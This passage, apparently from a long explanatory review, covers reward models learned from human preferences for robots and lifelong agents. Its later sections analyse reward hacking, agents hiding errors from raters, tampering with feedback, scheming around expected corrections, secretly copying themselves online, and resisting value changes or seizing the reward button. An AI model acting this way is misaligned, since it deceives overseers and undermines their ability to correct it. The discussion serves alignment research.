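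Also in 2022, Josh Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated playroom where people gave them instructions in ordinary language. The agents first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when an agent got closer to the instructed goal or further from it. The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between moments of the same recording and fitted a reward model to them. The rewards depended on the instruction, so one model covered many tasks. In live interactions, people judged agents trained with the reward model better than those that had only imitated.

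### Feedback while the agent is working

Someone watching an agent live cannot easily stop to compare clips. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used scores between −1 and 1 that 50 people gave while watching agents play three virtual games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person gave feedback for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games.

The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behavior at different times. Ji and Chen think people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed. Knox and Stone had suspected something similar about their trainers in 2009. A model trained to predict the scores directly would have to fit these inconsistencies.

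Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that a person gives within the same five seconds. Ten consecutive scores make 45 pairs, and the higher-scored behavior in each pair counts as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. The reward model trains on these pairs with the usual formula. When the person leaves, the model's output replaces the live scores, and the agent trains for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the other games.

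With the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than predicting scores directly. With all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the vote shares. This gave the best results overall, and it beat a detailed reward written by experts in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

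A household robot would need something similar because it has to keep working when nobody is home. But Pref-GUIDE treats all drift in people's standards as noise. If parents become less tolerant of loud sounds after a baby arrives, they would show it mainly by giving lower scores to the same behavior. Comparing scores only within five seconds removes that difference.

People also give feedback when they take over a robot's controls. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot would have chosen, and uses it to lower the critic's estimates for the steps that led to the mistake. Average success on five real-robot tasks rose by 24.5%. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats takeovers as preferences and tests this approach on three tasks with a Franka arm. Families would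 give this feedback without setting aside time for it, but only when someone is there to step in.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, provides the best recent evidence for using detailed human judgments on real robots. Raters named their own criteria and chose the better of two complete attempts on each. If one robot moves toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, it is easier to judge which was more hygienic and which was more careful than which did better overall. A single reward model learned from these choices to score an attempt on any criterion described in words.

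For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave more than 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. Across four tasks on a real Franka arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method beat the next-best one by an average of 38 percentage points. Each result comes from 20 attempts per method, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The raters' criteria changed as the robot improved. At first they checked whether it had made each fold in the shorts, and later they looked for wrinkles. Raters can record that kind of change with freeform preferences, because a new label for a new concern does not contradict an old score.

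But the policy in this system learns to reproduce recorded behavior together with the scores that behavior received, rather than to maximize the learned reward through a critic. At test time, the researchers condition it on high scores. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach a reward model fine distinctions, but not that the model would remain reliable as the reward of an agent that keeps searching for ways to increase it.

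### When an AI does the labeling

Comparisons can now come from a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, instead of from people. Given a description of the task, the model can compare two pictures of a robot's work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 114 methods, including RL-VLM-F, which trains a separate reward model on such comparisons. These labels are much cheaper than human ones, but the reward model also learns the vision-language model's mistakes.

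Other systems use a vision-language model as the reward model itself. *RoboReward* (2026) trains one to grade a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. Its larger version was the most accurate overall of 22 models compared on recordings of real robots, ahead of much bigger general-purpose models. More accurate grades also led to better learning in simulation and on real robots.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a vision-language model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It estimates how far a task has progressed, whether it is complete, and which of two attempts is better. For the last of these, software generated all the comparisons:

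- A successful attempt beats a failed one.
- An attempt that matches the instruction beats one that belongs to a different instruction.
- A video played forward beats the same video partly rewound.

On unfamiliar recordings, a model trained only to estimate progress ranked attempts with a correlation of 0.31 to the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding comparisons to the training raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

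The researchers then used Robometer as the reward for a real robot arm whose existing policy succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, the arm succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70%. People only had to reset the scene. Robometer had not been trained on either task, so this is strong evidence that one reward model can work for many tasks.

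However, the "preferences" in this training set record only whether a robot carried out its instruction, not whether somebody prefers a gentler movement or dislikes the robot's fingers touching the toast. These models need so little human labor partly because they are trained on a narrower question.

### What the best reward models still miss

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part or had another setback. The table shows, for each model, how many of its reported setbacks were real, how many of the real setbacks it detected, and how well its final scores ranked complete attempts.

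| Model | Reported setbacks that were real | Real setbacks caught | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 24% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 17% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Robometer-4B | 18% | 26% | 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | 21% | 4% | 0.31 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 28% | 27% | 0.26 |

The general-purpose models in the first three rows received each video as a sequence of frames. The setbacks they reported were usually real, but they missed at least three quarters of all setbacks. The other four models are specialized for robots, and most of the setbacks they reported had not happened. About one change in ten was a setback, so about 10% of setbacks reported at random would be real.

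Final scores were much more useful. With the best evaluators, the most complete attempt at a task received the highest score in at least three quarters of cases. This is accurate enough for choosing which recordings to learn from, but a reward given at every moment also has to fall when things go wrong. If a toddler pulls the folded laundry onto the floor and the reward doesn't drop, the robot has no reason to fold it again.

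Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, because it counts as progress if a model doesn't check the instruction. None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera had missed the outcome. When no view showed the task, most of the general-purpose models that compared two frames at a time still indicated progress. A robot had exploited the same weakness in human raters in 2017 by placing its gripper between the camera and the object.

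A common test of these models is whether their scores rise steadily during videos of successful attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that a program that ignores the video and reports the elapsed time gets a perfect result, better than all the evaluators.

These errors matter more once a robot trains on rewards that contain them. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer as the reward for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet in simulation. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. RoboReward produced the same pattern. With the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

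A standard formula explains why both outcomes can increase. If training also penalizes the policy for moving far from where it started, the ideal result changes the probability $p$ of each outcome $o$ according to its reward $r$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(o)\propto p_{\text{old}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer and score 0.8, 14% open the wrong one and score 0.75, and the other 69% achieve little and score 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the shares become 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common, even though the reward model ranks the right drawer highest, because they score far better than the attempts that achieve little.

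Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three cube arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

They fixed this by rendering each simulated attempt again with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, and having Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. They ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each row below.

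| Reward used in simulation | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on repaired images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repair works well for a drawer, but it would be dangerous in a home. If the robot breaks a vase while fetching a cup, the repaired images show the vase intact, because the instruction didn't mention it.

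### Tasks with an end

Most of these systems estimate progress toward a specific goal, so they mix value into the reward, as the Atari raters sometimes did. A robot that receives a reward of 0.9 per minute while a job is 90% done has an incentive to leave the job unfinished if finishing it would stop the reward. Robometer's training recipe avoids this by subtracting a penalty at each step and ending the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. A household robot has to keep operating after it folds the laundry, so its designers would need another way to turn progress into reward.

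Training also lasted for a fixed period. Robometer's real arm trained for 45 minutes, and the agents in Pref-GUIDE trained for an hour at most. The researchers could then count successes, and any bad behavior a policy had learned could not develop further because training had ended.

Researchers could count successes in these tasks because anyone can see whether a drawer is open or a pair of shorts has wrinkles. But a family may also want its robot to leave some of the cooking to a teenager who is learning, and no video of a well-cooked dinner would show whether the robot had done too much.

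## The case for a reward model that people correct throughout the agent's life

Parents who notice that their teenager has stopped cooking can tell the robot to hold back. Some researchers think a drive signal could rely on this kind of correction. The reward model would not need to be right on the day the robot arrives, as long as people kept correcting it and the robot kept learning from the corrected version. The fullest statements of this view are a 2018 research agenda from DeepMind and a 2025 book chapter by David Silver and Rich Sutton.

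### Separating the goal from the behavior

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to build agents that behave as their users intend. In their approach, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a reinforcement learning agent learns how to achieve it. Both keep learning at the same time, as in the Atari experiments.

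Keeping the reward model separate from the learning algorithm has practical advantages for a robot that lasts thirty years. If the robot misbehaves, engineers can check how the reward model scored the bad behavior. A high score means the goal is wrong, while a low score means the agent has learned badly. Engineers can also install a better learning algorithm without asking the family to teach its wishes again.

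One of the agenda's two assumptions is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people learn to read other people's intentions, and networks have learned other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take exponentially long with known methods, even though a proposed route is quick to check. They accept that there are exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, whose answers may be as hard to judge as to find unless they come with an explanation.

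They also give a short argument that a suitable reward exists. The agent could be rewarded every few steps if its own history is in the set of all possible histories in which it behaves acceptably. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will behave acceptably, if acceptable behavior is possible. But this doesn't show that anyone could learn such a reward from a practical number of answers. The argument also requires a reward that depends on the agent's whole history, whereas the Atari reward models scored a few frames at a time.

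### Five challenges and ten remedies

Leike and colleagues list five challenges, any of which could prevent the method from scaling up, and match ten possible remedies to them. The household examples in this table are added for illustration.

| Challenge | Household example | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | The family has no time to label enough clips | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
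| Feedback distribution | A baby arrives, and no past label involves one | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | The robot hides toys behind the sofa | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The robot starts a fire | Off-policy feedback, model-based learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
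| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the robot fails to learn what it favors | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

With online feedback, people keep labeling the agent's behavior while it learns, so their labels concern what it is doing now. This is the remedy closest to lifelong correction. Leike and colleagues support it with the example of Atari agents trained on frozen reward models. The agents learned to exploit the models' errors because no new labels arrived to correct them.

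Several remedies are meant to get more information from each answer. If the reward model estimates its own uncertainty, the agent can ask people about the cases where the score is least certain, and act cautiously or consult a person in the meantime. With hierarchical feedback, a parent might judge a single folded shirt and, separately, how well the robot ran the house that week. A parent could also give feedback in words, such as "not while the baby is asleep", instead of comparing a dozen pairs of clips.

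Existing films and books contain a lot of information about what people want. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating all the films longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of video, would cost roughly $50 million. Vision-language models, which learn from large amounts of images and text, have since made part of this plan practical.

Inductive bias is a network's built-in tendency to generalize in particular ways. Common networks extend trends in straight lines far beyond their training data, so an extreme situation can get an extreme reward. A network with a better bias would make fewer errors in situations nobody has labeled.

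Reward hacking takes two forms in the agenda. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model, as when the robot hides the toys. More accurate labels can fix this in principle, but they may not in practice, and Leike and colleagues call this doubt "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by deleting the family's complaints before the reward model trains on them.

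They partly address tampering with an agent that uses its world model to imagine the results of a plan and scores them with its current reward model. Suppose the robot imagines deleting the complaints and leaving the floor dirty. The altered reward model would later give the dirty floor a high score, but the current one gives it a low score, so the robot gains nothing by the plan. This protection is weaker in an actor-critic agent that plans years ahead, because it has to rely on its critic to estimate distant rewards, and the critic learns from the rewards the agent actually receives, including any that tampering has raised.

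Unacceptable outcomes need remedies other than online feedback, which comes only after something has happened. Off-policy feedback covers behavior that the agent has never tried. The family might judge a written description of a pan left on a hot stove, and a robot that scores its plans with the reward model could then avoid a fire without first causing one. Side-constraints block an action outright, which can be safer than a penalty because a robot may accept a reward of minus 50 if it expects 60 later. In adversarial training, a second agent searches for behavior that the reward model scores too highly, and people label what it finds, though this may require more labels than people can provide.

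Some outcomes are too technical or delayed for anyone to judge without help. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate a more capable one. A person judging an agent that writes novels might get help from other agents that summarize the plot and assess how the characters develop. In the household, a simpler system could search a year of recordings and report that the teenager cooked 40 times in the first six months and twice in the last six. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one level to the next.

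They emphasize that their agenda is not a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out. They also restrict it to one agent and one user, so it doesn't supply a way to combine the wishes of a family whose members disagree about the teenager's cooking.

### Measured signals and satisfied users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the most capable agents will learn mainly from years-long streams of their own experience. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

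"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. These can include people's reports, such as that a cake tasted good. An expert's opinion of the recipe is a prejudgement, because it is formed before anyone tastes the cake. Comparisons between clips of the agent's behaviour fall in between, because the rater sees what the agent's actions led to, but only for a second or two.

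A single measured signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward network that combines many. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. The network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network.

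Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. They do so in words, but one way to write it is

$$\max_w U(\pi_w),\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_w(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measurements at time $t$, $r_w$ for the reward network with adjustable weights $w$, $\pi_w$ for the behavior that earns the most reward under those weights, and $U$ for the user's satisfaction with that behavior. The agent solves the problem on the right by learning what raises the measured signals, and the system solves the one on the left by changing the weights when the user is unhappy.

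Suppose the fitness reward starts at 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep, and the agent is choosing between two plans that lead to the same heart rate. Under the first, the user walks 14,000 steps a day and sleeps six hours, which earns 20 points. Under the second, the user walks 9,000 steps and sleeps eight hours, which earns 17. The agent recommends the first plan, and after a week the user reports being exhausted. The system then raises the reward for sleep to 3 points per hour. The plans now earn 32 and 33 points, so the agent switches to the second.

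One complaint has changed how the network scores every later night of data. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a lot of autonomous learning. But reweighting can only help with what the inputs reveal. If the user's knee hurts and neither a sensor nor a report registers it, nothing will lead the network to reduce the steps.

The scheme resembles a mixture of innate drives whose weights people can change. If curiosity led the robot to open a sleeping child's door, the parents' annoyance would reduce the weight on curiosity.

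### Correction before the harm grows

Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that point. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but acknowledge that the approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

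Silver developed the argument in an interview for Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). He imagined a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. It would recognize signs of distress and happiness, and if it were making paperclips and they began to upset people, it would choose a different combination of signals to optimize. He also said that making this safe would still take a great deal of research.

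A reward model that people keep correcting has an advantage over any reward that designers fix in advance, because people can update it as the world and the family change. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Khurram Javed hold a "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, so the agent's approximations need continual updating. Their argument is about what an agent learns, but it applies equally to a reward model, which approximates what people want.

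Silver is now trying to build continually learning agents at Ineffable Intelligence, which the British government fund Sovereign AI (2026) has invested in. Sutton has emphasized human correction less when speaking about AI risk. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he attributed public fear of AI partly to politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose.

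### What the argument needs

Taken together, the two proposals depend on four premises:

1. People can judge behavior more easily than they can specify what they want.
2. If the reward model is wrong, the agent's behavior will show it.
3. People will notice and give feedback.
4. The feedback will change the reward, and then the behavior, before serious harm occurs.

The Atari and robot experiments support the claim that people can judge behavior that is hard to put into a formula, at least when they can watch it from start to finish. Raters could recognize a good backflip or a neatly folded pair of shorts, but they did not have to judge the effects of a year's behavior.

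In the cases researchers reported, errors showed up in behavior. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge became passive, and a robot arm opened the wrong drawer. But errors that never became visible are unlikely to appear in a paper, so these cases don't show how common such errors are. The researchers also had game scores and simulator records to help them look for errors.

The evidence that people will notice the reward model's mistakes is weaker. Raters believed that the gripper had grasped an object when it only appeared to. Distress signals could help, because the family would not have to label anything. The robot would still have to work out what caused the distress, since a father may come home upset about his job rather than the laundry. Some harms also cause no distress, as the teenager may be delighted never to cook and so never learn how.

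The 2017 experiments showed that new labels can repair a reward model, and relabeling old experience with the repaired model lets the agent's behavior change quickly. But mistakes in the games and robot tasks could be undone, so they didn't test whether a repair would come before the agent makes a mistake that can't be.

The time people have to correct a mistake depends on the mistake. If the robot vacuums too late, the family loses a few evenings of quiet before the correction takes effect. If it cooks too much, the parents may need two years to see that the teenager has missed chances to learn to cook, though the teenager can still learn. A fire does most of its damage before anyone can label it. Lifelong correction is therefore most convincing for mistakes that are frequent, visible and reversible, and a safe design would need some of Leike and colleagues' other remedies for the rest.

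People also have to remain able to correct the agent. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate people's corrections and plan around them.

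## The case that a reward which sees only behavior will be gamed

People can only correct what they find out about. If the household robot breaks a plate and leaves the pieces on the floor, the family marks the clip as bad. But if it hides the pieces well, the family sees a tidy kitchen and may mark the clip as good.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and the state of the world, and not on its thoughts. A reward model fitted to clips is behaviorist, and so is a game score or a count of the user's steps. Byrnes argues that any such reward will eventually make a capable brain-like agent scheme, meaning that it acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do serious harm. By his definition, an agent that never finds a chance is still scheming. Better security around the agent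 would therefore not prove him wrong, because his claim is about what the agent would want to do.

### Two rules with the same training signal

The family can penalize only the rule-breaking it detects. Suppose the robot takes a forbidden shortcut through the nursery 100 times. The parents notice 90 times, and the robot gets a reward of −10 each time. The other 10 times, it saves a minute and gets a reward of 2. A critic that treats all shortcuts alike will estimate their value at 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2, or −8.8, so the robot will mostly avoid them.

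But this critic's estimate is off by 10.8 whenever a shortcut goes unnoticed, and learning reduces such errors. Once the world model can predict when the parents will notice, the critic can value a shortcut at −10 if they are nearby and at 2 if they are out. The training signal has consistently rewarded staying out of the nursery only when someone might notice.

Byrnes argues that the agent won't necessarily settle on the first rule just because it is simpler, since existing programs already learn exceptions when these help to predict reward. For example, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Atari games, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue.

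In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes how an agent might develop a habit of breaking rules undetected. The agent first gets away with small violations that it could pass off as accidents, and it gradually learns that undetected rule-breaking is good in general. For example, it might start by not mentioning a minor problem, then keep unclear records, and later cover its tracks. After criticism from readers, Byrnes conceded that this argument is not decisive, because AI assistants that monitor the agent might keep the violations from getting much worse.

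For example, Byrnes says this could end with an agent secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could earn or steal money and buy computing power, which would help with almost any goal the agent had. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive either, since reinforcement learning often misses strategies that would earn more reward.

### Raters who see part of the scene

Raters have already rewarded behavior that only looked good, which is the first step of the argument. In the grasping test that OpenAI described in 2017, raters had a single camera angle, from which a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it. The agent could exploit this without knowing that raters existed, just by repeating what had earned reward.

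Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when the agent sees the whole situation and the rater sees only part of it. They assume that the rater considers what might have happened out of view and tends to prefer the behavior with the higher expected reward. With unlimited comparisons, the usual method then learns how good behavior looks to the rater:

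$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward a policy earns, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average total the rater would credit it with. $\bar E^{+}$ and $\bar E^{-}$ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the policy's behavior, respectively.

Training pushes the agent toward the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that is not the policy with the highest $J$, moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one lowers $J$ and raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. This is possible only if overestimation grows or underestimation shrinks. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because in the second the agent gives up real reward to make its good work visible. In a blog post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang compares overjustification to a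 child who is supposed to vacuum the house and follows the parents around to clean whichever room they are in.

Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. Installing a driver earns 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install a second program, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point, but the log then looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver.

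The table gives the results for two situations. In one, the second installation has a 50% chance of working, and a rater who sees no mention of it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the other, it has only a 10% chance of working, and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| Policy | First situation: real worth | First situation: apparent worth | Second situation: real worth | Second situation: apparent worth |
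|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first situation, the agent learns to hide errors. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater thinks −5 and 1 are equally likely and so scores it −2. An open failure is worth −4 and the rater scores it −4, so the agent gets a higher reward by hiding the failure. In the second situation, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the rater would probably see the short log as evidence of a cover-up, so the agent makes an attempt that will almost certainly fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

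Making the rater more suspicious is therefore not a simple fix. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better than showing them until the rater's suspicion passes five sixths (about 83%). Above that, good behavior can look so bad that the agent wastes effort proving that it hid no errors. Trust can also lead the rater to reward the wrong behavior. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence means success gives the agent 4.5 points for work it skipped.

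Lang and colleagues also tested a reward model that accounted for the rater's exact beliefs, using a program as the rater. In four cases where the ordinary method had failed, the new one found the best policy in three, though they consider one of these successes luck. It failed in the first situation above because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can separate the two.

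The theorem doesn't quantify how much worse the best-looking policy is, and the gap disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. There is also experimental evidence from language models. According to Lang's post, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback could make raters accept a model's wrong answers more often without improving its answers.

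Together with the grasping test, this is good evidence that agents learn to exploit what raters miss, but not that an agent would generalize from such cases to a lasting wish to escape supervision. Byrnes's argument for that step relies on reasoning about how more capable agents would learn and plan.

### Corrections that the agent expects

OpenAI's researchers noticed the fake grasp and fixed the scene. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train the agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if it does something wrong. He expects the loop to keep working for a good while and to produce impressive and profitable agents.

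He expects it to fail once agents are good at planning in the real world. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off or edit it will plan around this, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. If the household robot values late vacuuming and predicts that the family would penalize it, the robot can save it for when they are out.

A penalty can correct the critic after a noisy evening, but it comes too late once the agent has edited the reward function or copied itself to a computer that its owners don't control.

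Early failures, such as a clumsy attempt to hide something, might give people a warning. But Byrnes predicts that developers would use the same loop to remove the behavior they had caught and then believe they had solved the problem. Nobody can test this prediction yet.

### A choice among bad rewards

Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme would use people's satisfaction to adjust how the reward combines measured signals. Byrnes imagines a system that sets the weights on about 100 signals, and he argues that a capable agent could exploit any combination of them. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's hours of sleep can drug the user. An agent that maximizes Spanish exam results over five years could bribe the examiner.

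If every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behavior, adjusting them to satisfy the user doesn't help, however sophisticated the method. Byrnes calls this set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit".

The user's satisfaction is itself a measurement. Silver and Sutton mention that human feedback could also be the agent's single overall objective, with the other signals serving it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by altering them to show more happiness and less distress.

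He gives examples to support the claim that every option is bad, and he challenges critics to write down a reward that he can't game, but he doesn't prove the claim. How bad an option is also depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can only make recommendations cannot drug anyone, and raising its reward for sleep can fix a bad plan. The objection is serious for the superhuman agents with long-term goals that Silver and Sutton predict, because their proposal does not explain how to keep such agents from gaming the satisfaction signal.

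Rewarding only short-term results would make many of these strategies less attractive. An agent that has one hour to improve someone's fitness gains little from taking over a bank. Byrnes accepts that this could help, but he thinks it gives up the long-term planning that makes such agents useful.

A reader of Byrnes's post on behaviorist rewards argued that the limit may exist anyway, because training rewards an agent for what happens within some period, so the agent should want power only if power brings reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people judge plans by imagined consequences, however distant, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. The reader's point applies well to the Atari agents, which gave almost no weight to a reward a minute away, but much less to a robot whose designers want it to plan years ahead.

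### Catching the agent more often

A family could test its robot by pretending to leave the house while a hidden camera records the nursery. Researchers call such a trap a honeypot. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an agent but doubts that penalties for falling into them would make it dislike breaking rules. A prisoner whom guards punish after several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards gone, he walks out.

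The comparison is imperfect because a prisoner wanted freedom before he was in prison, whereas everything the robot wants comes from its training. The comparison therefore holds only if some undetected violations have already earned the robot reward. Byrnes thinks this is unavoidable, because an agent has to break rules sometimes to learn them, and no supervisor catches every borderline case.

More labels would make the reward model more accurate, but Byrnes expects that an agent that can fool a person can also fool a network trained on that person's judgments. Such networks also give odd outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning tends to find those inputs. Designers could penalize unfamiliar situations, but this would also discourage original solutions. One reader suggested subtracting a margin from the reward that shrinks as the reward model learns more, which would give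 the agent a reason to investigate a new idea cautiously before trying it. This is better than a fixed penalty, but it requires a reward model that can estimate its own uncertainty.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, has said he is most optimistic about a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent. AI assistants could help people evaluate behavior, much as Leike and colleagues proposed. Byrnes replies that the assistants would still miss some violations and that the agent would learn from those.

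A reader objected that Byrnes was assuming a flawless schemer and flawed overseers, when the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes answered with the example of a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then wants to go to space. Adults can easily keep the child off a rocket, but they would have to prevent every small climb to prevent the wish. The example clarifies that his claim is about the difficulty of controlling what the agent wants, which makes it less alarming. Assistants that reliably stopped the agent from acting on its wishes would prevent the harm, though for a lifelong learner they would have to do so for decades.

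### Whether the agent would want approval at all

Some critics question what the agent would learn to value. Its values may form early, when it is too weak to force anyone to give favorable feedback. It would then learn to care about what people actually like, because pleasing them would be its only way to earn reward.

Byrnes replies that a good learning algorithm can revise its early lessons. AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad, but later discovers positions in which giving up the queen wins the game. A lifelong learner has even more time to find such exceptions.

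His *Self-dialogue* (2025), which he wrote because he had strong intuitions on both sides, adds support for the critics. An agent can protect its current goals by avoiding experiences that would change them, just as a person can avoid nicotine addiction by never smoking. But an agent can't easily avoid small lapses in its own thinking. If it earns reward for saying what it believes, it will at some point say something it is only 95% sure of and earn the same reward, and later something it is 90% sure of. Labeling mistakes, like those of the Atari raters, also regularly expose the agent to experiences that could change its goals.

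The value function might instead learn some strange proxy that happened to predict reward in training, rather than "do what people want" or "get approval". Byrnes thinks this matters less for an agent that never stops learning, because experience usually corrects the value function. He points out that people eventually found ice cream, video games and fentanyl, which trigger their innate rewards very effectively. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. A strange proxy could survive in those cases, but that wouldn't help the family, because the robot still wouldn't want what they want.

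Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and argues that agents generally won't make reward their main goal. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the bin, the robot is thinking about trash when it is rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and throw it away. The robot may later learn what the button does, but this gives it no reason to seize the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer puts trash away.

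Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly without a world model. The 2017 agents used such methods. A brain-like agent would also use its critic to choose between plans, so the argument applies less clearly to it.

It also doesn't remove the danger that Byrnes describes. He expects agents to want to impress the people who grade them, but his argument about the secret copy doesn't depend on that. An agent that sincerely wanted to write a good scientific paper could also find stolen money and computing power useful. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI might take control of the reward button to keep people from changing its values. A robot that truly loved clean floors might therefore resist a family that had decided to tolerate more mess.

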